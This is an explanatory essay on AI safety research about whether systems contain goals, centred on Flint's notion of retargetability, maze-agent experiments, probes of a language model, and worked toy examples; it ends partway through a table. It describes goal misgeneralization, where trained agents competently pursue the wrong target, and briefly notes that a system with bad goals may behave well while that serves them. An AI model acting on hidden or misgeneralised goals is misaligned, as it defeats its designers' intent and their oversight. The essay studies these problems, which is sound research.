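# Retargetability as a test of whether a system contains a goal

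## What it means to ask whether a machine has a goal

A system that reliably brings about one outcome is retargetable if a small change inside it would make it bring about a different outcome just as reliably. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI, treat retargetability as a sign that a system contains a goal. Their interest in it grew out of a longer argument about what it means to say that a machine has a goal.

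Suppose a program steers a cartoon mouse through mazes that each contain a piece of cheese, and the mouse always reaches the cheese, however the walls are laid out. We would naturally say the program has the goal of reaching the cheese. This could mean that some part of the program represents "get to the cheese" and the rest works to bring that about. It could also be only our summary of where the mouse goes, as when people say a river is making for the sea. Watching the mouse reach the cheese more times would not tell us which of these is true.

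Programs of this kind exist, and nobody writes their rules for finding cheese by hand. The mouse's program is a neural network, a large mathematical function that turns an input (a picture of the maze) into an output (a probability for each possible move) through many layers of simple arithmetic. The network's weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that are set during training and then stay the same from maze to maze. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for one input, so they change whenever the mouse moves. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and here the network is the policy.

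Engineers train such a network by reinforcement learning. When the agent does what the designers want, it receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to reward more likely. After training, the network runs without the reward, and it may not contain a copy of the rule used to calculate rewards.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much can go wrong in that gap. They trained a maze agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, so that "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned exactly the same reward. Then they put the cheese in random places. The agent ignored it and navigated, quite competently, to the upper right corner. (When the training cheese lies anywhere in a five-by-five region of that corner, the result is messier: the agent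 that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied heads for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.)

A trained system may pursue something other than what its designers trained it for, which researchers call the inner alignment problem. Langosco and colleagues compare it to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but has produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. More varied training can help prevent the problem. In one platform game, an agent learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin was, rather than to the coin itself. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal, but designers have to think of the right variation beforehand.

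The mouse was still good at navigating the altered mazes, and that matters for how to correct its behavior. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a policy that acts incompetently in new conditions from one that competently pursues the wrong goal, and points out that the usual fixes can backfire on the second. For example, if a policy plans with an internal model of its surroundings but rates outcomes by a skewed standard, improving the model makes the policy better at achieving the wrong outcome. Preventing this requires a way to tell what a trained system is aiming at, which depends on what one takes a goal to be.

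### Goals as summaries of behaviour

On a behavioural definition, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict what the system does. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. Dennett held that a system that can be reliably predicted this way has beliefs in the fullest sense, and that no further fact about its insides could show otherwise.

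*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalises this idea. It starts from a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and measures how well we can predict an agent's choices by assuming it is optimising that function. With a utility function for reaching the cheese, a mouse that wanders at random scores lowest and one that always takes the one best step towards the cheese scores highest.

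Langosco and colleagues use a close relative. For an observed path τ they compare two explanations. One averages over possible reward functions R, weighting each by its prior plausibility η(R):

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

The other, p_device(τ), is the same sum taken over policies, which here are rules for moving that are not derived from any reward. If the first number is larger on average, the path looks more like it came from a system with a goal than from a mechanical rule. If the system also collects little of the intended reward, the goal has misgeneralised.

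Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that goals should be defined by behaviour. People ask whether an AI system has goals because they want to know whether it is safe and how well it will perform, and both concern what the system does. So two systems that act alike in every possible situation should count as equally goal-directed, even if one of them is just a huge table of stored answers. Nobody could record a system's behaviour in every possible situation. Shimi's later essay *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* denies that his view makes him a behaviourist, and grants that in practice one probably has to look inside a system to find out what it would do. What one finds there is evidence about the goal, which is still defined as a pattern in the behaviour.

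Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* uses two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe to show why complete behaviour matters. One reads the rules and searches possible continuations for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a table. They play identically under the ordinary rules. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table-based program loses to almost anyone. For Shah, saying that the first program is trying to win means predicting how it will act in circumstances it has not yet met.

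The same behaviour can fit too many goals, usually because there is too little data to tell them apart. The platform-game agent ran to the right-hand end of the level, which fits both "move right" and "move to the tall wall at that end". Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments before they could favour the first explanation.

More data would not solve the deeper version of this problem. For any policy, one can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the histories the policy produces and 0 to all others. The policy maximises this function perfectly. By that standard, even a stone has the goal of staying where it is, and saying that a system has a goal rules nothing out. Specifying the list of possible goals in advance does not help either, because an agent that pursues a goal skilfully behaves just like an agent that wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong.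 Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, proved a result of this kind about inferring people's values from their actions. One of Shimi's critics applied the result to Shimi, arguing that one can infer a goal from behaviour only after assuming something about how a system with a goal would act.

Shimi accepts the assumptions. He replies that taking the intentional stance already means assuming that the system acts sensibly on its beliefs, and that not every goal then fits equally well. He suggests scoring a candidate goal by how single-mindedly the system pursues it, and marking down trivial candidates such as "end up in some state or other". He admits that he has no rule for goals that tie on both counts. His reply deals with the stone and, I think, most silly utility functions, but a training set like the one with the corner cheese produces exactly such ties. New mazes break the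 tie for a cartoon mouse, but there may be no comparable test for a system whose dangerous situations nobody can safely stage.

### Goals as parts of the machinery

Under a mechanistic definition, whether a system has a goal depends on its internal workings. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay from the same debate, an agent has a goal in this sense if it can be separated into the goal and an optimisation process that pursues it. The part that holds the goal should be fairly compact, and the process should be able to achieve the goal in a broad range of environments. Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a system can be separated this way. A program that solves mazes may search systematically, following each path to its end and backing up when it fails, or it may use a good set of heuristics, shortcuts that estimate which turning is promising.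 Shimi objected that two such programs would behave differently on some maze, even if they match on all the mazes anyone has tried.

He may well be right about that, but critics of the behavioural view doubt that it helps his case. One of them drew a comparison with anger. We care whether people are angry partly because it helps us predict whether they will hit us, but hitting would be a poor definition of anger, since angry people often hit nobody and boxers hit each other without anger. The same critic pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The full program searches through possible continuations of the game, while one of its component networks judges positions without any search and still plays very good Go by itself. An observer would struggle to tell the two apart from their moves, yet knowing which one searches helps greatly in predicting how they will play on unfamiliar boards.

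Another critic objected to the inference itself, arguing that if goals cause behaviour and behaviour causes harm, then goals can help to predict harm without being definable in terms of behaviour. A disease, similarly, can help to predict a fever without being a fever. Shimi conceded that his original argument probably fails, but he kept its conclusion. The remaining dispute is smaller than it first looks, because both sides expect to learn about goals by examining the internals of systems. They differ over whether what they find there is the goal itself or evidence of it.

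There are also practical reasons to examine a system's internals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that an agent may fail to reach its goal because it lacks the ability, and that a system with bad goals may behave well as long as doing so serves those goals. They add that behavioural experiments could in principle identify a goal if the agent were a perfect optimiser that generalised perfectly and the experimenter could design any environment for it. Language models are unlikely to meet those conditions.

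In their own experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, moved through small grid mazes written out as text. They trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The reconstruction blurred the goal square and the agent's position across neighbouring squares, but on average 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the reconstructed one. On behaviour alone, those moves count against the claim that the model was heading for the goal square. The reconstruction suggests instead that the model may have been heading there with an inaccurate representation of the maze. Some of the agreement must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often two of them are good, so the figure is only suggestive.

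### Doubts about both definitions

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively by either approach. Much of their argument concerns how specifically to describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? Would it still go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow? Each extra condition gives a slightly different goal, and there is no general method for choosing the right one. They also replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Random and optimal steps now lead to the same end, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

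Looking for a goal inside a system is also difficult. Different systems, or even different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in entirely different ways, so there may be no common trace to look for. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has only learned to look for something yellow will end up seeking cheese in a world where the yellow things are cheese.

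Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly, but acknowledge that the classifier may have been inadequate. That possibility deserves more attention than they give it, because networks that learn the same task separately can arrive at very different weights. The experiment therefore tests whether a goal has a signature that all networks share. It does not test whether some part of a particular network functions as that network's goal, which is the question relevant to the mouse.

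The argument about granularity is harder to dismiss. Still, it shows that we must make the question "what is the goal?" more precise before we can answer it, which is true of many questions that do have answers. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are willing to keep the existing measures as rough tools, provided researchers state the assumptions behind them.

### Changing something to see what happens

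Psychologists who study animals met a version of this problem decades ago. A rat that runs to the same spot in a maze for water may be after the water, or it may be running out of habit. *The syntax and semantics of goals*

A 2026 paper describes the standard test, which is to move the water somewhere else. If the rat stops running to the old spot after minimal training, experimenters count this as evidence that it represents the water as a goal. A rat acting out of habit would keep running there. Moving the cheese in the mouse's maze is the same kind of test, and it showed that the agent was seeking the corner.

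A neural network can be examined more thoroughly than most rats, because every weight and activation can be inspected and changed. Inspection alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because information about a goal can be decoded from a place in the network where changing it doesn't affect what the network does. Arghal and colleagues used a probe to read the approximate position of the goal square from activations in a single layer of their language model, but editing single layers at the points where the probe had read them did not change the model's choices. Edits had an effect only when they covered all layers at once, and only at certain places in the text.

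*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests by intervention to distinguish systems with mechanisms that store goals from those that only appear to have goals. One such test is for retargetability, a property Alex Flint defined for optimising systems in general. The experimenter makes a small change inside the finished system and checks whether its target moves. The target is the outcome the system tends to bring about from many starting points. If some part of the maze network represents the place to go, the right edit to that part should send the mouse to a different square, by a route as good as its old one to the cheese. If "its goal is the cheese" is only our summary of many separate habits, there is no obvious reason why any small edit should redirect the mouse this way, and most edits should just make it worse at mazes.

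## The definition: a small change, the same competence, a different target

The idea of retargetability comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), which is only partly about agents and their goals. Flint asked what a program that solves an optimisation problem has in common with a team of people building a house. His answer is that both are optimising systems. Such a system tends to move from any of a wide range of arrangements (the basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set (the target configurations), even when something disturbs it on the way.

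If the builders are sealed in a large chamber with food, tools, materials and a blueprint, they will build the same house however the timber is stacked at the start. If someone gets in at night and takes down a wall, the builders will put up another the next day. But if the intruder scrambles the contents of the chamber so thoroughly that no builders are left, no house will appear, because the system is now outside its basin.

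Many things fail the definition because they have no target. If you move one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, they all come to rest in different places. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but nothing brings back a molecule that is already outside.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets the definition, which may seem too broad. One reviewer of the essay pointed out that mathematicians already call what Flint describes an "attractor", and that bacteria and runaway global warming would also count as optimising. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page about the same problem, accepts this consequence. It treats simple attractors as boring optimisers and keeps the word "agent" for a more interesting class. We then need to work out what separates boring optimisers from interesting ones, and Flint's measures are a start.

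### Robots, balls and trees

Flint measures optimising systems in three ways. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car still gets to its destination if you shift it to another part of the road, but probably not if you change critical bits in its computer's memory. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Retargetability is whether a "microscopic perturbation" could give the system different target configurations while leaving it just as much an optimising system as before.

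His main example of retargetability is a robot that moves a vase to a certain place. A few registers in its memory determine where the vase should go. If you change those registers, the robot and the vase together tend towards a different arrangement, and the robot copes with obstacles as it did before.

The ball in the valley is the opposite case. If you push it, it will still roll to the bottom, but in general no microscopic change to the ball or the valley will make it settle somewhere else. You would need a larger change, such as digging. Flint then adds a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom. This makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, but also easier to break, since cutting a wire or flipping a single bit may disable the robot. A few of these tiny changes would redirect the robot instead of disabling it.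 For example, flipping the sign in the right calculation would make it take the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest.

Flint calls a tree an intermediate case. It grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, but no part of the tree does the optimising while another part undergoes it. To change the shape of a grown tree's leaves, one would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once. The timing of the edit also matters, because every tree begins as a single cell, and a small edit to that cell's DNA would end up in all the others.

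Flint also discusses a person who is trying to make money and could not do so without a liver. He thinks questions such as whether the liver is an optimiser of the person's income often have no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Retargetability does at least distinguish the liver from the brain. Some small change in the brain might set the person to work just as effectively at something else, whereas no small change to the liver would, even though damage to it could stop the person from earning.

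### From optimising systems to goals

Flint offers retargetability as one dimension along which optimising systems differ. He doesn't use it to define having a goal, and he sets aside the question of whether optimisation requires intentions when he discusses the tree. He comes closest to such a definition when he writes that changes like flipping the sign in the robot's code "may point to a concept with some similarity to that of an agent". He adds that if we can find changes that align a system's target with our own goals, we have a way to move between basins.

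Other researchers developed the idea of retargetability in different directions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) applied it to decision rules that can be made to favour different outcomes by permuting their inputs, such as rewards (parametric retargetability). *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* made it a key feature of general-purpose search, a problem-solving process that accepts many different targets as input. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues link it to agency most explicitly. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, they list eight dimensions of agency, including retargetability, how much influence a system has and how coherently it pursues a goal over time. They propose to measure retargetability by which changes to a utility function the agent adapts to. On this view, retargetability is a matter of degree, and a system could be highly retargetable while scoring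 poorly on the other seven dimensions.

Flint had applied the word "retargetable" to whole systems, but Mini and colleagues applied it to goals inside a neural network, concluding from experiments that the goals of their maze network were "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". This shift is harmless if we already know that the network has goals, and they did have separate evidence from its behaviour, but a test for whether a network has goals can't assume that it does. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* comes closer to using retargetability as a test. The project tried to find a capacity for goal-directed reasoning in a small agent trained by reinforcement learning, and to redirect it to a different target. The attempt failed, but the project did find reflexes tied to particular goals, which edits could partly redirect.

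Flint's definition doesn't say that a goal is a separate part of a system's mechanism. Treating a successful redirection as a sign of a goal adds that assumption. Retargetability also doesn't show whether a system is competent in unfamiliar surroundings. Flint's reviewer argued that an agent must be able to steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, so agency requires learning as well as optimisation. A robot that can put a vase anywhere in one familiar room is highly retargetable, but it might fail in an unfamiliar room.

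*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes a similar test using reversed tic-tac-toe, but that test changes the rules of the game, which the searching program reads. A test for internal retargetability keeps the game the same and changes something inside the player.

### The test on a program that finds square roots

One of Flint's examples is short enough to try the whole test on. It is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with an estimate, x, and correcting it again and again. On each pass it makes three calculations:

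objective = (x² − 2)²

gradient = 4x(x² − 2)

new estimate = x − 0.001 × gradient

The objective is zero when x² equals 2 and grows as x² moves away from 2. The gradient is the slope of the objective, so subtracting a small multiple of it from the estimate lowers the objective. The step size, 0.001, keeps each correction small. If the first estimate is 1.0, the gradient is 4 × 1 × (1 − 2) = −4 and the new estimate is 1.004. After roughly 1,300 passes, the gradient is almost zero and the program stops at 1.41421.

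Now suppose that someone tests the program's robustness by interrupting it and overwriting the current estimate with 10. The next estimates are 6.08 and 5.23, and the program still converges to 1.41421. Flint points out that this is unusual, since most programs crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites a variable while they are running.

Flint gives the basin as every number the computer can store, but with this step size it is much smaller. Any value above 0 and below about 15.9 leads back to 1.41421. If you overwrite the estimate with exactly 0, the slope there is also 0, so the program stops at once with the wrong answer. If you write in 16, the next correction overshoots to −0.256 and the program settles on −1.41421, the other square root of two. If you write in 100, the next estimate is about −3,899, and each later correction is larger.

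Changing the 2 that the gradient line subtracts to a 3 retargets the program. At an estimate of 1.0, the gradient is now −8 instead of −4, so the first step goes to 1.008 instead of 1.004. The program ends at 1.73205, the square root of three, after roughly 900 passes. It also recovers from overwritten estimates over almost exactly the same range as before, so this small edit changed the target and left the competence intact.

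Writing in 16 also changed the final answer, but it didn't retarget the program, which still has the same two resting points. You can tell by disturbing the program again. If you overwrite the estimate with 1.0 as it approaches −1.41421, the program goes back to 1.41421. After the change from 2 to 3, estimates of 1.0 and 10 both lead to 1.73205.

Changing the 2 to a 3 in the line labelled "objective" does not move the target. The program calculates the objective on every pass but never uses the result, because the slope has its own formula on the next line. Someone looking for the program's goal would naturally start with the "objective" line, and could even use its value to track how close the program was to the square root of two. The label makes no difference to the test, since a change can move the target only if it is made to a part that affects what the program does. Arghal and colleagues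 found a less clear-cut case of this when they edited single layers of their language model.

The 2 in the gradient line is only part of the program's goal, though. If you keep that 2 and change x² to x³ in the same line, the program finds the cube root of two, 1.25992, although it recovers only from estimates up to about 6.3. Even in this eight-line program, "find the square root of two" is not written in any one place, because the 2 sets the number whose root is taken and the rest of the line sets which root.

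### What the tester has to decide

Flint's definition sets no numerical threshold for how small a "microscopic" change must be or how different the new target must be. With the square-root program, any reasonable thresholds give the same verdict. In harder cases, the verdict depends on four things the tester has to specify: how large the edit may be, how much competence has to survive, how many targets the system must be able to reach, and whether the tester can predict the new target before making the edit.

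The size of an edit is easiest to state for a computer program. In the standard code for text, changing a 2 to a 3 flips a single bit. The tester also has to know which of the program's about two thousand bits to flip, which takes another eleven bits of information, but the total is still very small.

Two programs can each move a mouse to the upper right corner of an empty room of 20 by 20 squares, by a shortest route from any square. The first stores the column and row of its destination, which takes ten bits, and heads there. The second stores a move for each of the 400 squares and no destination. Its moves are up from every square below the top row, right along the top row, and stop in the upper right corner. Sending the mouse to the lower left corner instead, again by shortest routes, requires changing at most ten bits in the first program and all 400 entries in the second. If a tester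 allows edits that large, the table is retargetable, but so is every other program, because one can always write a new program over the old one.

The test has to consider how much of the new solution an edit already contains, as well as how many bits it changes. A program that simply prints 1.41421 can be made to print 1.73205 by changing five digits, which is a small edit, but the tester has to work out those digits first. For a hundred-digit answer, the tester would have to work out a hundred. To retarget the square-root program, the tester supplies only a 3, and the program finds the root. The size of an edit also depends on the unit used to measure it. Changing the leaves of a grown tree means altering an enormous number of molecules, but the instruction "make this change to this gene in every cell" is short.

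Lowering the standard for competence changes what counts as retargeting. Changing only 39 entries in the table-based mouse program sends the mouse left along the top row and then down the first column to the lower left corner. The mouse now gets there from every square in the room, but if it starts next to the destination, it climbs to the top of the room, steps left and comes back down, taking 39 steps where one would do. Whether this is the same competence depends on whether the tester counts arrivals or steps. Similarly, if you change the 2 in the square-root program's gradient line to a 0, the estimate moves slowly towards 0, but the program takes nearly 70 million passes and stops early, at about 0.0014.

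If the test required only the right answer, and not recovery, a pocket calculator would pass. Typing 3 instead of 2 before pressing the square-root key gives 1.73205. But nothing in the calculator works towards that number from different starting points, so it is not an optimising system on Flint's definition.

Flint's wording requires only one alternative target, which is a weak requirement. Changing two entries in the mouse's table makes the mouse stop one square to the left of the upper right corner. The entry for that square becomes "stop", and the entry for the corner becomes "left". The mouse then reaches its new destination from all 400 squares, still by shortest routes. The table is fully retargetable by this measure, but equally small edits can't redirect the mouse to a destination on the far side of the room.

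The square-root program can reach a range of targets. With the given step size, it finds the root of any positive number below 250 that replaces the 2. At 300 it alternates forever between about 12.7 and 19.7, on either side of the root. This limit seems reasonable. Requiring a system to reach every conceivable target would be too strict, since a robot that moves vases shouldn't fail the test because it can't leave one hanging in mid-air.

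Prediction matters because people can find a working edit by chance. Flipping one bit of the character 2 in the gradient line has eight possible results. Three are other digits (0, 3 and 6), and the other five make the program crash. Someone who flipped bits at random would soon find a new target but might learn very little from it. Someone who understood the line could correctly predict, before changing the 2 to a 6, that the new target would be 2.44949.

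A neural network with millions of weights offers far more possible edits, so a tester is more likely to find one that works by luck. Rajcic and Søgaard warn that a departure from the best strategy in a network's parameters can be almost arbitrarily far from the intended goal in human terms, so a small edit does not guarantee a small or intelligible change in what the system does. A tester who tries ten thousand edits and keeps the one that works also adds about thirteen bits of selection to the result, on top of the information in the edit itself. Naming the target beforehand guards against this, as long as the tester reports the misses. It also makes the misses useful. Someone who predicts 17.32 for the square root of 300 and sees the program jump around that value learns that the target also depends on the step size.

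## Systems on which the test gives a disputed answer

The square-root program is an easy case because the test gives the answer most people would expect. Some other systems pass even though few people would say they have a goal, and others fail even though they plainly pursue something.

### Systems that pass too easily

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by comparing the room's temperature with a setting and switching on a heater when the room is colder. It brings the room back to 20 degrees after a cold night or after someone leaves a window open. If you turn the dial to 23, it holds the room at 23 just as well. The edit is tiny, the dial offers a range of targets, and you can read the new target from it in advance. The dial is on the outside of the case, but it moves a setting inside that stays the same while the room's temperature changes.

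One can accept this result and say the thermostat has a minimal goal. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, rank a thermostat below a fish in agency, and a fish below a human. A thermostat can vary only how much heat it calls for. Still, one part of it sets an outcome, and the rest brings about whatever outcome that part sets.

The opposing view is that too many systems count as having goals under this test. Ovens and fridges would, and so would a toilet cistern, since bending the arm that holds the float changes the level at which the water stops. If a cistern has a goal, then learning that an AI system has one tells us little about whether it will find new ways around obstacles, which is much of what people want to know.

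The objection is a good one against anyone who thinks that passing the test shows a system is an agent in some rich sense. It is weaker against a more modest reading of the test. The thermostat does store its target in one place, and it seems unimpressive because all it can do is switch one heater on and off.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, a 2021 essay that tries to make Flint's measures precise, suggests that it may be hard for a system to be both retargetable and robust, because something in its surroundings may retarget it. For example, a thermostat can correct for an open window, but if a child turns the dial, it won't restore the original setting.

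The essay's definition of retargetability also makes it easier to see how a system could pass the test without deserving to. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that change step by step under fixed rules. A system is a pattern of live cells, and its surroundings, or context, are whatever else is on the grid. A pattern is robust for an outcome P within a set of contexts C if it brings about P in every context in C. Then:

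*A pattern p is retargetable for a set of outcomes G if there is a set of contexts C such that, for every outcome P in G, some pattern q that differs from p by a small change is robust for P within C.*

A system is more retargetable if G and C are larger and the changes are smaller. One of the essay's examples is a glider gun, a pattern that keeps firing smaller patterns, called gliders, across the grid. If you rotate the gun a quarter turn, the gliders arrive in a different quarter of the grid. The rotation moves many cells, but it counts as a small change because the instruction for it is short.

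The definition requires a suitable q close to p for each outcome. It doesn't require p and q to work in the same way, so a program can pass by storing a separate solution for every target. Suppose the mouse in the empty room of 20 by 20 squares has a program with a hundred tables, one for each square in the lower left quarter of the room. Each table lists a move for each of the 400 squares, taking the mouse up or down to the correct row and then along it. A number from 1 to 100 selects the table. Changing at most seven bits of this number sends the mouse to a different square by a shortest route from anywhere in the room, but the mouse then uses none of the table entries that took it to the old square.

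This program passes on three of the four things a tester has to specify. The edit is seven bits, even smaller than the ten that may be needed to redirect a program that stores a column and a row. The new routes are perfect, and anyone who knows how the tables are numbered can predict where the mouse will go. The program fails only when the tester's range of targets includes some outside the stored list. The upper right corner is not on the list, so to send the mouse there by shortest routes, the tester has to rewrite a table. Even the most suitable table, the one for the stored square nearest that corner, needs changes to 211 of its 400 entries. The program that stores a column and a row still needs changes to ten bits at most.

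Trying new targets doesn't always reveal whether a system relies on a list of stored solutions. If the program had 400 tables, one for every square, the room would have no new target to try. A system without a list may also fail at a new target. The square-root program fails at 300 because its steps are too large, and a thermostat set to 60 degrees fails because the heater is too weak. With an unfamiliar neural network, the tester doesn't know which solutions it has stored or what range of targets it should be able to reach.

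Damaging the program is more informative in these cases. Scrambling the table in use sends the mouse astray only until you select another table, whereas scrambling the rule that the column-and-row program uses to reach its destination sends the mouse astray whatever the destination. This test works even with 400 tables, but the tester must know which part to damage.

A general-purpose computer raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a laptop is planning delivery routes, and someone changes a file name in its settings so that it starts a chess program instead. Changing a few characters has turned a good route planner into a good chess player, but the chess program had no part in planning the routes. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* includes a pattern that works as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and counts it as retargetable because changing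 the input on its tape changes its output. If the machine runs whatever program is on its tape, the possible targets include anything that a short program can compute.

We can exclude these cases by requiring the competence to be in use before the edit, meaning that the parts that bring about the new target were already bringing about the old one. The laptop's processor did arithmetic for the route planner and now does it for the chess program, but that isn't enough, because a program that reached no target would need the processor too. The edit has to preserve whatever gets the system to its target from many starting points, which in the square-root program is the repeated correction of the estimate.

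Sharing can also be partial. If the route planner and the chess program both call the same search routine, one giving it roads and the other chess moves, then the laptop uses some of the same competence for both tasks and passes the test to that extent.

### Systems that pursue something and fail

A simple heat-seeking missile might have two heat sensors and steer towards whichever side is hotter. It can approach an aircraft from many directions and follow it through turns, but it has no setting that specifies its target. To make it home in on a ship's radar signal, an engineer would have to replace the sensors. Swapping the wires from the two sensors is a small edit, but the missile would then turn away from heat, and in open sky it would not head anywhere in particular. In a closed hall with one cold corner, the same swap might send it to that corner, so whether the missile counts as retargetable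 depends partly on its surroundings.

A small creature might live entirely by reflexes. It turns away from light, walks quickly in dry air and slowly in damp air, and stops when something touches its back. Together these reflexes bring it under a rotting log from almost anywhere on the forest floor, though nothing inside it represents the log. If you reverse its response to light, it wanders into bright places, slows down wherever the ground is wet, and probably dries out. To make it reach sunny rocks as reliably as it reached the log, you would have to change most of its reflexes together.

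One reply to these cases is that both systems have goals and the test is wrong to deny it. On this view, the missile is pursuing the aircraft in the sense that matters to the pilot, to whom it makes no difference whether the target is stored in a memory register or built into the design of a sensor.

The other reply is that the missile and the creature each have a tendency but contain no goal as a separate part. This fits the mechanistic definition of a goal. It also explains why we can't change the creature's destination without changing how well it gets there, since its response to light helps determine both.

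The two replies agree about what the missile does and what would happen if someone rewired it. The second better describes what the test measures. This matters to anyone who wants to correct a system, because they can replace a separate goal but may have to rebuild a creature made of reflexes. But anyone who accepts the second reply can't treat a failed test as reassurance, because a missile with no separate goal is just as dangerous to the aircraft.

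### The same cases under two other accounts

Philosophers began to argue about machines like these in the 1940s, as thermostats, speed governors and guided weapons became common. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes the theory that grew out of this debate, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel called the system-property theory and others call the cybernetic theory. Its early defenders included Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Richard Braithwaite. According to the basic version of the theory, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome if its behaviour is plastic and persistent. Behaviour is plastic if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different routes, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise have prevented the outcome.

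Under the theory, whether a system has a goal depends on how it is organised now, whatever its history. A system that came about by accident could have a goal, and Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon might be organised to kill people its designer never meant to harm. The theory counts the thermostat, the missile and the creature as having goals. It also counts the mouse with a hundred tables, whichever table it is using, because plasticity and persistence don't depend on where the target is stored.

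The theory has trouble with goals that a system never reaches. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. It is hard to explain what makes this an attempt to catch a mouse by appealing to what the cat would do if one appeared. The cat's owner might offer the cat salmon at that moment, and it would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream, but that doesn't mean it was crouching there for cream. Adding that the cat would catch the mouse unless something got in its way doesn't help if "something" covers anything that would stop the cat, because the claim is then true of every outcome and explains nothing.

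Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real power of a system, which explains what the system would do but can't be reduced to facts about what it would do. He mentions the rival idea that an internal representation determines the goal even when the system never achieves it, but he finds it hard to see how simple systems could literally have representations.

Retargeting can help with some of these failures without settling what counts as a representation. Suppose a badly adjusted thermostat, set to 20, overshoots so much that the room keeps swinging between 15 and 25 degrees. If turning the dial to 23 moves the swings to between 18 and 28, that is evidence that the thermostat was aiming at 20. Strictly, the thermostat still doesn't pass the test, because it has little competence to preserve. This method can't show what a missile that always misses was aiming at, because the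 missile has no setting to change.

The second account comes from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

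choose right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choose left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice should choose left. If it does, it was choosing its direction because of where that direction led. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

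Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the mouse's position to have no effect on whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse can learn this. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. The retargetability test doesn't make this distinction by itself.

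"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same applies to most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy is frozen and generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different one. A trained maze network would therefore usually not be an agent by this definition, even if a small edit could send the mouse anywhere.

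In the comments on *Discovering Agents*, a post about the paper of the same name, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The author contrasted such cases with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Roman Leventov, another commenter, objected that people think of agents as physical systems and would find it very odd to call a system together with its creation process an agent.

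Only some of the verdicts below come from the papers that proposed the definitions. The rest apply those definitions to other cases. In the retargetability column, a system passes only if the competence was already in use.

| System | Retargetability test | System-property theory | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Passes | Has a goal | Agent only together with its designers |
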